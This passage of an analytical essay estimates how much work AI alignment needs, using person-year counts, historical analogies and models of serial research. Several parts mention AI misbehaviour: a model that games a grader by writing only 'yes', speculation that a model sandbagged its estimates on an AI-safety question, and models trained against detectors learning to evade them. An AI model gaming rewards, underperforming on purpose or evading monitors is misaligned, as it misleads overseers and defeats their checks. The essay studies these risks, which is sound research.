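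They also disagree about how small the steps are. Hubinger says progress is smooth but exponential, so each model improves on the last by more than the previous one did. A researcher who helped build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, replied that the index has risen in a roughly straight line, and that any exponential becomes a straight line if you plot its logarithm. Neither trend shows how much harder each model is to oversee than the one before, which is what matters here.

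Hubinger's remedies are mostly experimental. He wants more work on "model organisms", models that researchers give a known fault so that they can practise finding and removing it. He also wants a science of predicting what a training method will produce, because developers will eventually have to trust a training run whose results they can't check. This is more than testing and correcting, but much less than a theory of minds. Animal breeders could similarly predict roughly what a cross would produce long before anyone knew about genes.

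### Four years after "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gave 43 reasons to expect disaster in 2022. A week later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, published a reply that accepted about half of them. At least one reader who went back to both in 2026 had expected to disagree with the replies to Yudkowsky as much as with his list, but came away much more impressed by Christiano. Christiano had correctly predicted that companies would train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and that the first big gains in science would come from people working alongside such systems. Yudkowsky expected many of the problems to appear after a sharp gain in capabilities, whereas progress up to spring 2026 was fast but fairly even. He also thought it would be very hard to make a system accept correction, but today's AI agents usually change course when a user changes the instructions.

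Critics of Yudkowsky's list mainly complain that it is hard to test, because so many of its claims apply only to "sufficiently powerful" AI. His defenders reply that he was describing systems that could take over, which current ones can't. They add that danger need not grow at the same pace as ability. It might follow a ReLU curve, $\max(x, 0)$, where $x$ tracks ability. If $x$ starts at −50 and rises by one each month, the danger stays at zero for fifty months and then climbs, even though $x$ rises steadily throughout. Someone who had watched only the first fifty months would have no evidence of danger.

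The defenders are right that smooth progress doesn't prove the optimists' case, but it does count against one version of the pessimists' case, in which a system goes from harmless to overwhelming within days, before anyone has studied anything like it. Christiano's good record is not straightforwardly reassuring. Mother Jones quoted him in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) as seeing a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government.

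### Steam engines, aeroplanes, bombs and ciphers

Steam engines ran for well over a century before anyone had a proper theory of them. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen built a more practical engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and physicists set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. The inventors had some science to draw on, since the early engines depended on air pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated in the 1640s, but mostly they built engines and fixed what broke. Boilers often exploded. In 1865 an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people, but the disaster left other engineers able to make safer boilers.

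The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even this level of difficulty would probably kill us. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot developed a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall. Earlier steam devices were stationary pumps that didn't need brakes, so seventy years of experience with them hadn't revealed the problem. A commenter objects that Olah's scale measures how much effort alignment takes, not whether people can recover from mistakes. That is a fair reading, but it means we can't judge from alignment's place on the scale whether engineering will be enough, because even an easy problem can be fatal if people have to solve it on the first attempt.

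The Wright brothers also flew, in 1903, with little theory. They didn't use the mathematics of lift, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were only then working out. But they did need good measurements. After their 1901 glider performed badly, they built a wind tunnel, tested some two hundred small wings, and found that a standard figure for air pressure was about 50% too high. By the end of 1902 they had made around a thousand glides, many of them close to the ground over soft sand, and had learned to steer before they added an engine. They learned control by flying gliders, so their example, which some people cite as proof that control should come before power, is closer to Garriga-Alonso's approach than to working out the theory first.

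With nuclear weapons, the theory came before the engineering. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first chemical evidence of fission in December 1938, and physicists calculated that a bomb was possible years before anyone could build one. Enriched uranium was so scarce that the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 without testing the complete design. Its designers trusted it because they understood the physics and had measured the parts. Before the first test of the plutonium bomb in July 1945, some of the scientists also asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. No experiment could safely answer that question, so they settled it by calculation.

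Nuclear weapon designers had a good but incomplete theory. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. If physicists had instead been wrong in calculating that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct the mistake.

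Cryptography needs theory for a different reason, because its failures often go unnoticed. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of Germany's military Enigma machine in 1932, and Germany still relied on Enigma in 1945. Its users had plenty of experience with the machine, but a broken cipher looks the same as a sound one to the sender. Modern designers therefore try to prove that anyone who breaks a cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, though that belief can be wrong. *AI #197*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in December 2026 the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography.

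These cases suggest that people can do without a theory when they can see their failures, survive them and easily try again. Steam and early flight met all three conditions for society as a whole, although failures could kill crew and passengers. Enigma's users could not see that it had failed. The builders of the uranium bomb could not make many attempts, and nobody could have survived igniting the atmosphere. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and history is biased in favour of trial and error because people can only record failures that somebody survived.

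Needing a theory also doesn't guarantee that researchers will find one. The designers of the atomic bomb already had quantum mechanics and nuclear physics, and modern cryptographers had two centuries of number theory, but alignment researchers have nothing comparable.

### Are AI's failures cheap, visible and survivable?

Many alignment failures are easy to fix. One developer trained a language model to get "yes" answers from an automatic grader that answered yes or no. The grader was slightly more likely to answer yes whenever the model's text contained the word "yes", so the model first grew more agreeable and eventually wrote nothing but "yes". The failure was obvious, and fixing it took little computing time. The developer could also have stopped training before the collapse, which is the usual remedy. The model would then have seemed normal but still leaned towards "yes", and this bias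 would have been much harder to notice.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. OpenAI has also reported, as Lindsey notes, that people can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. This matters for Leike's premise that people can check the work of a human-level AI researcher. They might still be able to check its finished papers and code, but they would see less of how it chose what to try and what to leave out.

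The failures so far have been survivable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

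METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Still, if Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the good record of 2025 and 2026 supports Garriga-Alonso's claim that people can survive failures now, but gives much less support to the claim that they will keep surviving them, because the main protection shrinks with every more capable model. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

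The premise that progress is gradual is also less certain now. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Faster progress could come from more frequent releases rather than bigger steps, but people would then have half as long to study each step before the next, and Garriga-Alonso's induction depends on their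 catching most failures in that time.

The researchers best placed to replace testing with understanding have lowered their aims. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly for a full explanation of how they function. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into words was going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

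Nobody yet understands why these systems behave well, and two leading teams no longer expect to find out soon by analysing the networks piece by piece. We can infer less from this about whether trusting the systems requires such understanding. A monitor can reveal a bad intention without explaining where it came from, much as a smoke alarm works without a theory of combustion. However, Lindsey's team does not yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

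Finding a bad intention is also easier than removing it. Hubinger thinks developers could be able to tell that a model has the wrong aims but unable to correct them, because training a model against a detector may teach it to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave's probes still worked after that kind of training, but the model was far from superhuman.

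## How much work is left, and how do people estimate it?

Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, whether it needs a theory of minds or only better training and monitoring. The best-known way to compare guesses is a scale of difficulty that Hubinger borrowed from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah's diagram marks five levels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. If alignment is trivial, it will take developers little effort beyond their normal work. A problem like the steam engine would take long tinkering, and one like Apollo would take a huge programme whose managers know roughly what they have to build.

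In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger doubts that alignment is quite as hard as settling P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check, but filling in a very large one seems to be much harder. Stephen Cook posed the question in 1971, and mathematicians had still not answered it in spring 2026.

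### Putting person-years on the scale

Olah's marks have no units, but an April 2026 post, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tries to supply them by estimating how many person-years each job took. Its author got most of the figures by asking language models for Fermi estimates, which are approximate answers found by multiplying several rough guesses.

| Job | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
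| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

The steam-engine figure covers only people who worked mainly on safety, and boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of it. The scientists who developed thermodynamics contributed 500–1,200 person-years, less than 5% of the total, although their work took about sixty years. The inspectors' share is also unreliable. The post puts it at 10,000–20,000 person-years, but its own description of 500–1,500 inspectors over 45 years implies 22,500–67,500.

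More than 95% of the work on Apollo came after 1958, when the United States began spending heavily. The rocket pioneers of 1903–1945, including Tsiolkovsky and Goddard, contributed only 250–350 person-years.

The author guesses that solving P versus NP might take a surprisingly small 6,000–60,000 person-years in total, about the same as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. So beyond Apollo, Olah's scale measures how badly a job needs a new way of thinking instead of how much labour it takes, and a government can't produce a new way of thinking simply by hiring more people.

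The language models' estimates differed most for alignment. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 first estimated 3,500–7,900 person-years, then 9,000–23,000 and 12,000–26,000 after searching for more sources. Estimates from Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 3,800 to 12,600. Most of the difference came from how far each model scaled up a count by Stephen McAleese, who includes only full-time safety researchers. The author wanted to include part-time and independent researchers too. But several estimates for this wider group start below 5,000, the bottom of the range for McAleese's narrower group, even though the wider group must have done at least as much work.

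The author couldn't find a good reason for the gap. He considered that one of the models might be giving bad answers on purpose because the question was about AI safety, but he couldn't tell whether such a model would overestimate or underestimate. In the end he took the lowest and highest figures, together with a little work on how neural networks learn, and used 10,000 as a middle value.

### From work done to years left

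He judges that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if you leave out routine, detailed work of the kind boiler inspectors did. He calls this a gut feeling. If people have done $D$ person-years of work, and that is a fraction $f$ of the whole job, the work left is

$$R = D\,\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

With $D = 10{,}000$, this comes to 40,000 person-years if the job is 20% done and 90,000 if it is 10% done. A thousand researchers would need 40–90 years to finish, and five thousand would need 8–18. So on this estimate, alignment could take most of a century or about a decade, depending on how many people work on it. The estimate could also be much too high or too low, since the author's range for $D$ leaves anywhere from 14,400 to 243,000 person-years.

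The post doesn't say how many researchers there are now, but the number can be estimated from its figures. Citing McAleese, it reports that the field grows by roughly 20% a year. If the field has always grown at that rate, all the work done so far equals about five and a half years of work by today's researchers. If that work totals 10,000 person-years, there are about 1,800 researchers now, and the full range of totals gives 660–4,900. By McAleese's stricter definition, the number would be roughly 900–1,400.

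Growth makes a big difference to the forecast. While a field grows at a steady rate $g$, the total work it has done grows at about the same rate. A job that is 10% done is finished when that total has grown tenfold, so the time left is

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

At 20% growth a year, this is about 13 years if the job is 10% done and 9 years if it is 20% done. The formula no longer contains $D$, so the differences between the language models' estimates of past work hardly matter here. The result depends much more on $f$, which rests on a gut feeling.

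The author hopes the work will be finished within five years, because he thinks very capable AI could arrive soon after that. At the present growth rate, the field would be 25% done by then, or 50% without the routine work. If growth rose to 50% a year immediately, those figures would be about 40% and 80%, and the field would finish in roughly six to eight years. Many people want to join the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, rose from 460 for the summer of 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later. The author thinks the main shortage is money to train and employ them.

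He supports his 10–20% estimate with a long survey of what alignment researchers have achieved, mostly in the last four or five years. He then places alignment on Olah's scale by comparing it with other fields at the point when people had put in similar amounts of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and most of thermodynamics but still had 75–88% of the work ahead of them. Rocketry reached 27,000 person-years around 1954, when an American test missile could fly 200 miles before crashing. He thinks alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was after similar work, and probably more advanced than rocketry was, so he expects alignment to take more work in total than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo.

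The rocketry example also shows how badly people can misjudge the time left. By the post's count, rocket engineers in 1954 had done less than 1% of the work needed to reach the Moon. Most informed observers would have said a landing was decades or generations away, but it took fifteen years. They could have been right about the amount of work and still got the date wrong, because they didn't foresee that a government would pay for millions of person-years of it.

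A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objects that researchers get much more done in a year now than they did in the nineteenth century, because they have better tools and share results faster. The author replies that his 10% figure is based mainly on progress in the last five years, so it already accounts for this. That is a good defence of his forecast for alignment, but not of his comparison with steam engines, because a person-year of alignment research now might achieve as much as several person-years of steam engine research did then.

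### What if most of the work does not count?

The calculation assumes that present alignment research will also help with superintelligence. The post suggests that to put alignment near P versus NP on the scale, you need to believe that much of this research won't help, and that success depends on some abstract advance that few people are working on or nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that only 500 of the 10,000 person-years count. The good results from the other 9,500 wouldn't be evidence of how far along the field is, so we would no longer have any reason to believe the 10–20% figure. The useful workforce would also shrink from about 1,800 people to about 90. If the real problem needed another 10,000 person-years, a constant workforce of 90 would take about 110 years.

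The calculation also fails if people can't divide the work. Five thousand researchers can do 90,000 person-years of work in 18 years only if each of them can always do useful work without waiting for someone else's result.

The author doubts that alignment depends on one deep discovery. He says that safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing weaknesses until the result is safe enough. Cryptography is an exception, but he expects alignment to be more like nuclear or air safety. He also doubts that controlling a more intelligent system requires a mechanism too clever for that system to understand. He knows, for example, that hormones such as oxytocin reward him for family life and that evolution put them there, but he doesn't want to escape their influence.

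That example also gives reason for worry. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but the author admits that he cares only weakly about doing so. He has considered becoming a sperm donor, which would help, but never got round to it. An AI system that cared as weakly about its makers' aims would serve them poorly. He answers that people design things better than evolution does, and that an AI system needs to care about the real aim and not only about the rewards that usually go with it. How to build such a system is one of the problems that agent foundations researchers are trying to solve, so the example doesn't show that we can do without their work.

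### Is ten years a tenth of a century?

People who think deep theory is necessary have also tried to judge how much of it they have. One of the best exchanges followed Ben Landau-Taylor's article *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* (Palladium Magazine, 31 January 2025), which criticises efforts to slow AI down. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that slowing down was meant to gain time for technical research, and others began to ask how much time the research would need.

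The writer who doubted that a hundred years would be enough works at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. He saw real progress in about ten years of agent foundations, including logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But he didn't feel that the decade's work was on track to be a clear tenth of what was needed, and he wasn't sure it made sense to count in tenths.

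He was also pessimistic because of how the field had grown. He estimated that the number of people working on "alignment" had risen about a hundredfold, but that most had chosen problems that were easy to study over the ones that mattered. He guessed that he would have perhaps a 25% chance of success if he had a century to build the field slowly and shape its culture. Even that guess assumed fewer distractions than he was used to, since his chief executive had just lost nine months to litigation after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

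*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, by the writer who replied that the field did look on track for a hundred years, lists results that he sees as possible first steps towards a science of intelligence. Researchers had largely explained how a limited mind, which can't consider every possible theory, can still predict new data from old. They had early theories of what algorithms neural networks learn, and some of these had begun to build on each other. They had also studied when two different minds should arrive at matching concepts. He thought that all the money spent on AI safety over twenty years, including policy work, added up to less than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs in one year, which is about €1.2 billion.

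He would feel mostly good about having a hundred years, even if humanity still had to align superintelligence on the first try. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even three hundred years of theory without retries would end in a wrong answer. The reply doesn't explain how researchers would notice such a mistake. Researchers can test their ideas on small neural networks, but Yudkowsky and Soares would say that these are the wrong systems to learn from.

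Another commenter thought the field was too small for its slow progress to mean much. He argued that deep technical problems usually need a genius of the kind seen a few times in a generation or a large group of very able people, and often both. A proper attempt might have a dozen researchers as good as Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, at each of a dozen universities. He accepted that this could fail too, and gave the example of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, who tried in the early twentieth century to put all of mathematics on a complete logical footing. If the whole world had joined them, the commenter said, people might have reached Gödel's proof that this is impossible a little sooner, but they would probably have wasted even more time.

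Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, thought even this commenter was too hopeful. He described the task as understanding minds deeply and fully, and said it was much harder than anything humanity had done. He thought that perhaps no group alive today could do it, and that it might take many hundreds of people of that rare ability, though he admitted making up the number. He called logical induction a genius insight but thought it had little value for alignment, so he and the previous commenter disagreed about whether one of the field's best results was progress.

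Elsewhere, Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment to reaching the Moon with only the technology of ancient Greece. He thinks most current alignment research is like drawing better naked-eye sketches of the Moon. Some interpretability research is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses and telescopes. Steering a model by adding patterns to its internal activity is like mixing substances at random, which might one day produce an explosive and later a rocket fuel. Agent foundations is like the mathematics that eventually led to calculus. It would be needed in the end, but it takes an extremely long time. He also imagines an approach nobody knows yet that would solve alignment within fifty years, just as some approach might have taken the Greeks to the Moon in a hundred.

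He calls the analogy tacky, and it illustrates his view more than it supports it. But it exposes a weakness in the person-year estimates. The April 2026 post starts its count for Apollo in 1903, when Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, which gives 69 years. Starting from Archimedes, who died in 212 BC, would give nearly 2,200. The post leaves out calculus, chemistry and metallurgy because the rocket pioneers already had them. If alignment still lacks its equivalent of calculus, the comparison with Apollo starts much too late. Success at making chatbots behave is only weak evidence that alignment already has that equivalent.

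### How long do open problems stay open?

You can also try to estimate the time without judging the field's progress, by asking how long hard theoretical problems have usually taken. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports such an estimate for mathematics from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them, and updated the list in 2020. Its method also includes unsettled conjectures. For instance, one posed in 1950 and still open in 2020 counts as having taken at least seventy years.

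The share still open after $t$ years closely follows the curve

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/117},$$

which means that half of the conjectures were settled within 117 years. A new conjecture would have about a 6% chance of falling within ten years, 16% within thirty and 45% within a hundred.

A theory of minds might need answers to several problems. Suppose it needed answers to all four that recur in agent foundations, from what a goal is inside a learned system to how to build a system that accepts correction. If each problem behaved like one of these conjectures, with a 45% chance of being settled within a century, independently of the others, the chance of settling all four in that time would be $0.45^4$, or about 4%. Reaching an even chance would take about 310 years. The problems are probably not independent, since an answer to one could help with the rest, so these estimates are too pessimistic if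 all four really are like conjectures.

The curve also implies that a conjecture that has been open for a century is no more likely to be resolved in the next decade than a new one. If that were true of alignment, past work would bring the answer no closer, and it would make no sense to say that the field is 10% done. But the curve mixes easy and hard conjectures, so it can't show that work on any particular one makes no progress. A conjecture that stays open for a century is probably one of the hard ones, which could hide the progress that people have made on it.

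Bergal warns of several biases. People may remember old conjectures better if somebody eventually proved them, which would make the typical wait for a proof look too short. They may also remember especially hard conjectures better, which would make it look too long. Wikipedia's conjectures are famous, and a field's ordinary problems may take much less time to solve.

All the data come from a period when people did nearly all the mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra had made ten further advances in mathematics, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The mathematician Timothy Gowers once predicted that computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform pure mathematics within a century. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports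 that GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

So I don't think the 117-year figure is still a good forecast for a conjecture stated today. It is harder to say what should replace it. If AI settled every conjecture ten times faster, the half-life would be about 12 years, and the even chance of settling four would come after 31 years instead of 310. But we can't estimate the real speedup by counting successes. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine in April (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that AI models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and that most of their failures went unreported. The models have become much stronger since then, but this selection would still distort the estimate. If a model solves ten problems from a list of a thousand, that is impressive, but alignment researchers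 can't choose whichever problems turn out to be easy, and anyone who needed one particular answer from that list had only about a 1% chance of getting it.

The conjecture data also leave out the time before anyone states the conjecture. Researchers in agent foundations are still looking for the right mathematical objects, so much of the theory has nothing yet for a mathematician or an AI system to prove. Getting to a precise conjecture can take decades. Cook, for example, posed P versus NP thirty-five years after Turing's paper on computing machines.

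## How much of the work has to be done in sequence?

A hundred times as many mathematicians might have got from Turing's paper to P versus NP within a few years, or progress might still have been slow because the ideas had to come one after another. It is similarly uncertain how much adding researchers would speed up work on alignment.

Soares invented numbers to show how much it matters whether work has to be done in sequence. Suppose that aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 useful person-years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

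The minimum time depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence, even if the total amount of work stays the same. If the four pieces can be done in parallel, the work takes at least 25 years. If they form two chains of two, it takes at least 50. If each piece needs the result of the one before, it takes at least 100. In that last case, a government that hired a million researchers would still wait 100 years, although 90% of the work could be finished in the first five.

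Soares seems to assume that the four pieces can be done side by side. He imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away, so the serial research finishes with a year to spare. Anything that brings AGI two years closer then leaves too little time for that research, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. He uses this to criticise researchers who justify making AI more capable by the alignment research they do along the way. But if the four pieces have to be done one after another, AGI in 26 years is already 74 years too early, and losing two more hardly matters. His argument is strongest when the longest chain of research would take about as long as the time left.

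Nobody has measured the longest chain of steps in alignment research that must be done in sequence. One reader adds that planners may not know which steps those are until they see the results of work done in parallel. For instance, experiments on many small networks might show that two of the four pieces are the same problem.

### Why theory might take generations

Soares thinks alignment research is easiest to divide among many people when it stays close to observing real systems, since a thousand people can study a model's behaviour at once, and hardest when it needs new concepts. In his reading of history, a field often grows up around slightly wrong ideas, and its first researchers build tools on them. A later generation learns the tools while young, sees where they fail and finds better ideas. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that five years could be enough, however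 many people join, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

One of his examples is mathematical analysis, the theory behind calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth century using infinitely small quantities that nobody could properly define. Augustin-Louis Cauchy put limits at the centre of the subject in the 1820s, and Karl Weierstrass made the definitions precise some decades later. The foundations took well over a century of serial work, but people used calculus successfully throughout. Builders of a superintelligence could rely on an unfinished theory in the same way only if its errors were harmless or easy to see.

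A reader objects that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial human activities. Engineering projects can use far more people at once, as they do in wartime. The reply in the same discussion is that many engineers could help once somebody has worked out how to align AI in principle, but that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem.

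Another reader points out that machine learning became powerful without decades of work to develop its concepts. He thinks we are probably doomed if alignment needs deep concepts that nobody can reach by experiment, so he works as if it doesn't need them. That may be a sensible way to choose a research project, but it isn't evidence that theory can go faster.

### Einstein and Grothendieck

Soares finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without one researcher withdrawing for several years to rethink the basic concepts. A reader replied that mathematicians had greatly increased what Einstein and Grothendieck could do.

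Einstein began extending relativity to gravity in 1907 and published the finished theory in November 1915. According to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023), in the summer of 1912 Einstein asked his old classmate Marcel Grossmann, by then a professor of mathematics, whether any geometry suited his problem. Grossmann came back the next day and told him to use Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. Einstein might have spent months finding this out alone.

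Einstein and Grossmann soon came close to the answer. Janssen and Renn report in *Arch and scaffold* that Einstein considered the equations of his first November 1915 paper three years earlier, during this collaboration. He dropped them for a flawed version, which the two men published in 1913. Janssen and Renn (2015) also describe, in *History*, how his friend Michele Besso warned him in August 1913 that the new equations failed for rotating systems. Einstein ignored the warning and discovered the fault himself in 1915.

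Besso's warning suggests that some of the eight years were avoidable. But Janssen and Renn think Einstein needed the flawed theory. By working it out with several colleagues, he learned how to solve the problems of physical interpretation that had made him give up the better equations. Soares describes the same pattern, in which people have to build on a wrong idea before they can replace it. Einstein, however, replaced his own idea within about three years, so nobody had to wait for a new generation to do it.

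Weinstein concludes that the friends contributed a great deal but that the basic framework remained mostly Einstein's. But Einstein was not the only person who could have finished it. The mathematician David Hilbert became interested after Einstein lectured in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and by November Einstein was rushing to publish because he feared Hilbert would finish first.

Grothendieck's case fits Soares's account better. Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, and Grothendieck rebuilt it largely to attack the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions such equations have in finite number systems. Jackson's *Comme Appelé du Néant* quotes Grothendieck's colleague David Ruelle, who said that Grothendieck had worked on the foundations twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for ten years, and was by then on level 0 of a building that must be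 ten levels high. Taken literally, that is a century of work for one person.

Grothendieck had help. Jean-Pierre Serre told him what was in the literature and explained the Weil conjectures to him in a form that caught his interest. Jean Dieudonné turned his drafts into finished text. Michael Artin helped develop one of the main tools, and a group of gifted students wrote up the seminars and took on problems that Grothendieck chose for them. So once he had the central ideas, many people could work on them in parallel.

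Even so, he badly underestimated how long it would take. In 1959 he expected his treatise on the foundations to be ready in three years, or four at most. *Alexander Grothendieck, Permanent Professor from 1958 to 1970*, from IHES, the research institute near Paris where he worked, dates the writing of the first four chapters to 1960–1967. The other chapters he planned never appeared. His former student Pierre Deligne proved the last of the Weil conjectures in 1974, 25 years after André Weil published them, which is coincidentally the length of one of Soares's serial pieces.

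It is hard to say how long the field would have waited without Grothendieck. In 1957 he presented a new version of the classical Riemann–Roch theorem. Armand Borel, who wrote up the proof with Serre, said the statement was ten years ahead of anybody else. But Gerard Washnitzer proved it independently in 1959.

Grothendieck had also not trained in the framework he replaced. He came from a different branch of mathematics, and Serre recalled that Grothendieck's knowledge of classical algebraic geometry was "practically zero". Serre was there to fill the gaps.

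### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

Soares supports his point about generations with the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) quotes the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman, who regards this as folk mythology that comforts researchers after a journal rejects their work.

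Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of the idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow topics these scientists had worked on to about 31,000 similar topics whose leading figures were still alive.

After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers on the topic than expected from the comparison. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9% more, and within five years their extra papers made up for the whole decline. Their increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations.

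Few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Some of the delay in a field may therefore come from this reluctance to enter it, which the field could in principle overcome while its stars are still alive.

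The newcomers do not fit Soares's account well. Most had published little or nothing on the topic before, but they were not necessarily young. They drew on ideas from outside it, much as Grothendieck did. If outsiders can supply the new angle, a field may not need to spend 25 years training a new generation on its mistakes.

This evidence comes from biomedicine, where researchers mostly work within a settled framework, and the newcomers' papers didn't overturn that framework. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics with its very small teams, which agent foundations resembles. They also cite earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. Those findings count against Planck's remark, but Soares is more concerned with who invents new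 ideas than with who accepts them.

The deaths also give a rough measure of how much a leader helps others. Collaborators' total output falls by only 5–8% after a star dies, according to research cited in *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*. Many of those who stopped publishing on the star's topic probably switched to another.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

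Soares's second argument for long serial times is that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many highly skilled people would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he sees each newcomer with the vision to lead research set off in a new direction. He thinks Yudkowsky's research and Christiano's don't help each other, and that neither went faster when John Wentworth, another theorist, joined the field. Like-minded colleagues and practical support might make one leader twice as fast, but Soares has tried several ways to get multiple leaders to pursue one line of work together, and none succeeded.

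He doesn't blame anyone for this, because there are many possible directions and nobody knows which is right. But it could make the wait very long. If every leader's approach needed exactly 30 years to succeed, a hundred leaders who started today would still take 30 years.

A reader replied that research has no fixed timetable. Suppose that $n$ programmes work independently, and that each takes a time drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. An unfinished programme then has the same chance of success every year, about 3%, however long it has already run. The chance that one programme is unfinished after $t$ years is $e^{-t/30}$, so the chance that all $n$ are unfinished is

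$$\left(e^{-t/30}\right)^n = e^{-nt/30}.$$

The average wait for the first success is therefore $30/n$ years, where $n$ is the number of programmes. With ten programmes, it is three years, the same time ten leaders would need if they divided one 30-year job perfectly.

This is too optimistic when $n$ is large. A hundred programmes would succeed after less than four months on average, before most newcomers had learned the subject. Another reader suggested that each attempt needs some minimum time. If that minimum is $m$ years, and only the rest of the 30-year average is exponential, the first success comes after an average of

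$$m + \frac{30-m}{n}$$

years.

| Minimum time ($m$) | 1 programme | 10 programmes | 100 programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 30 | 12 | 10.2 |
| 20 years | 30 | 21 | 20.1 |
| 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |

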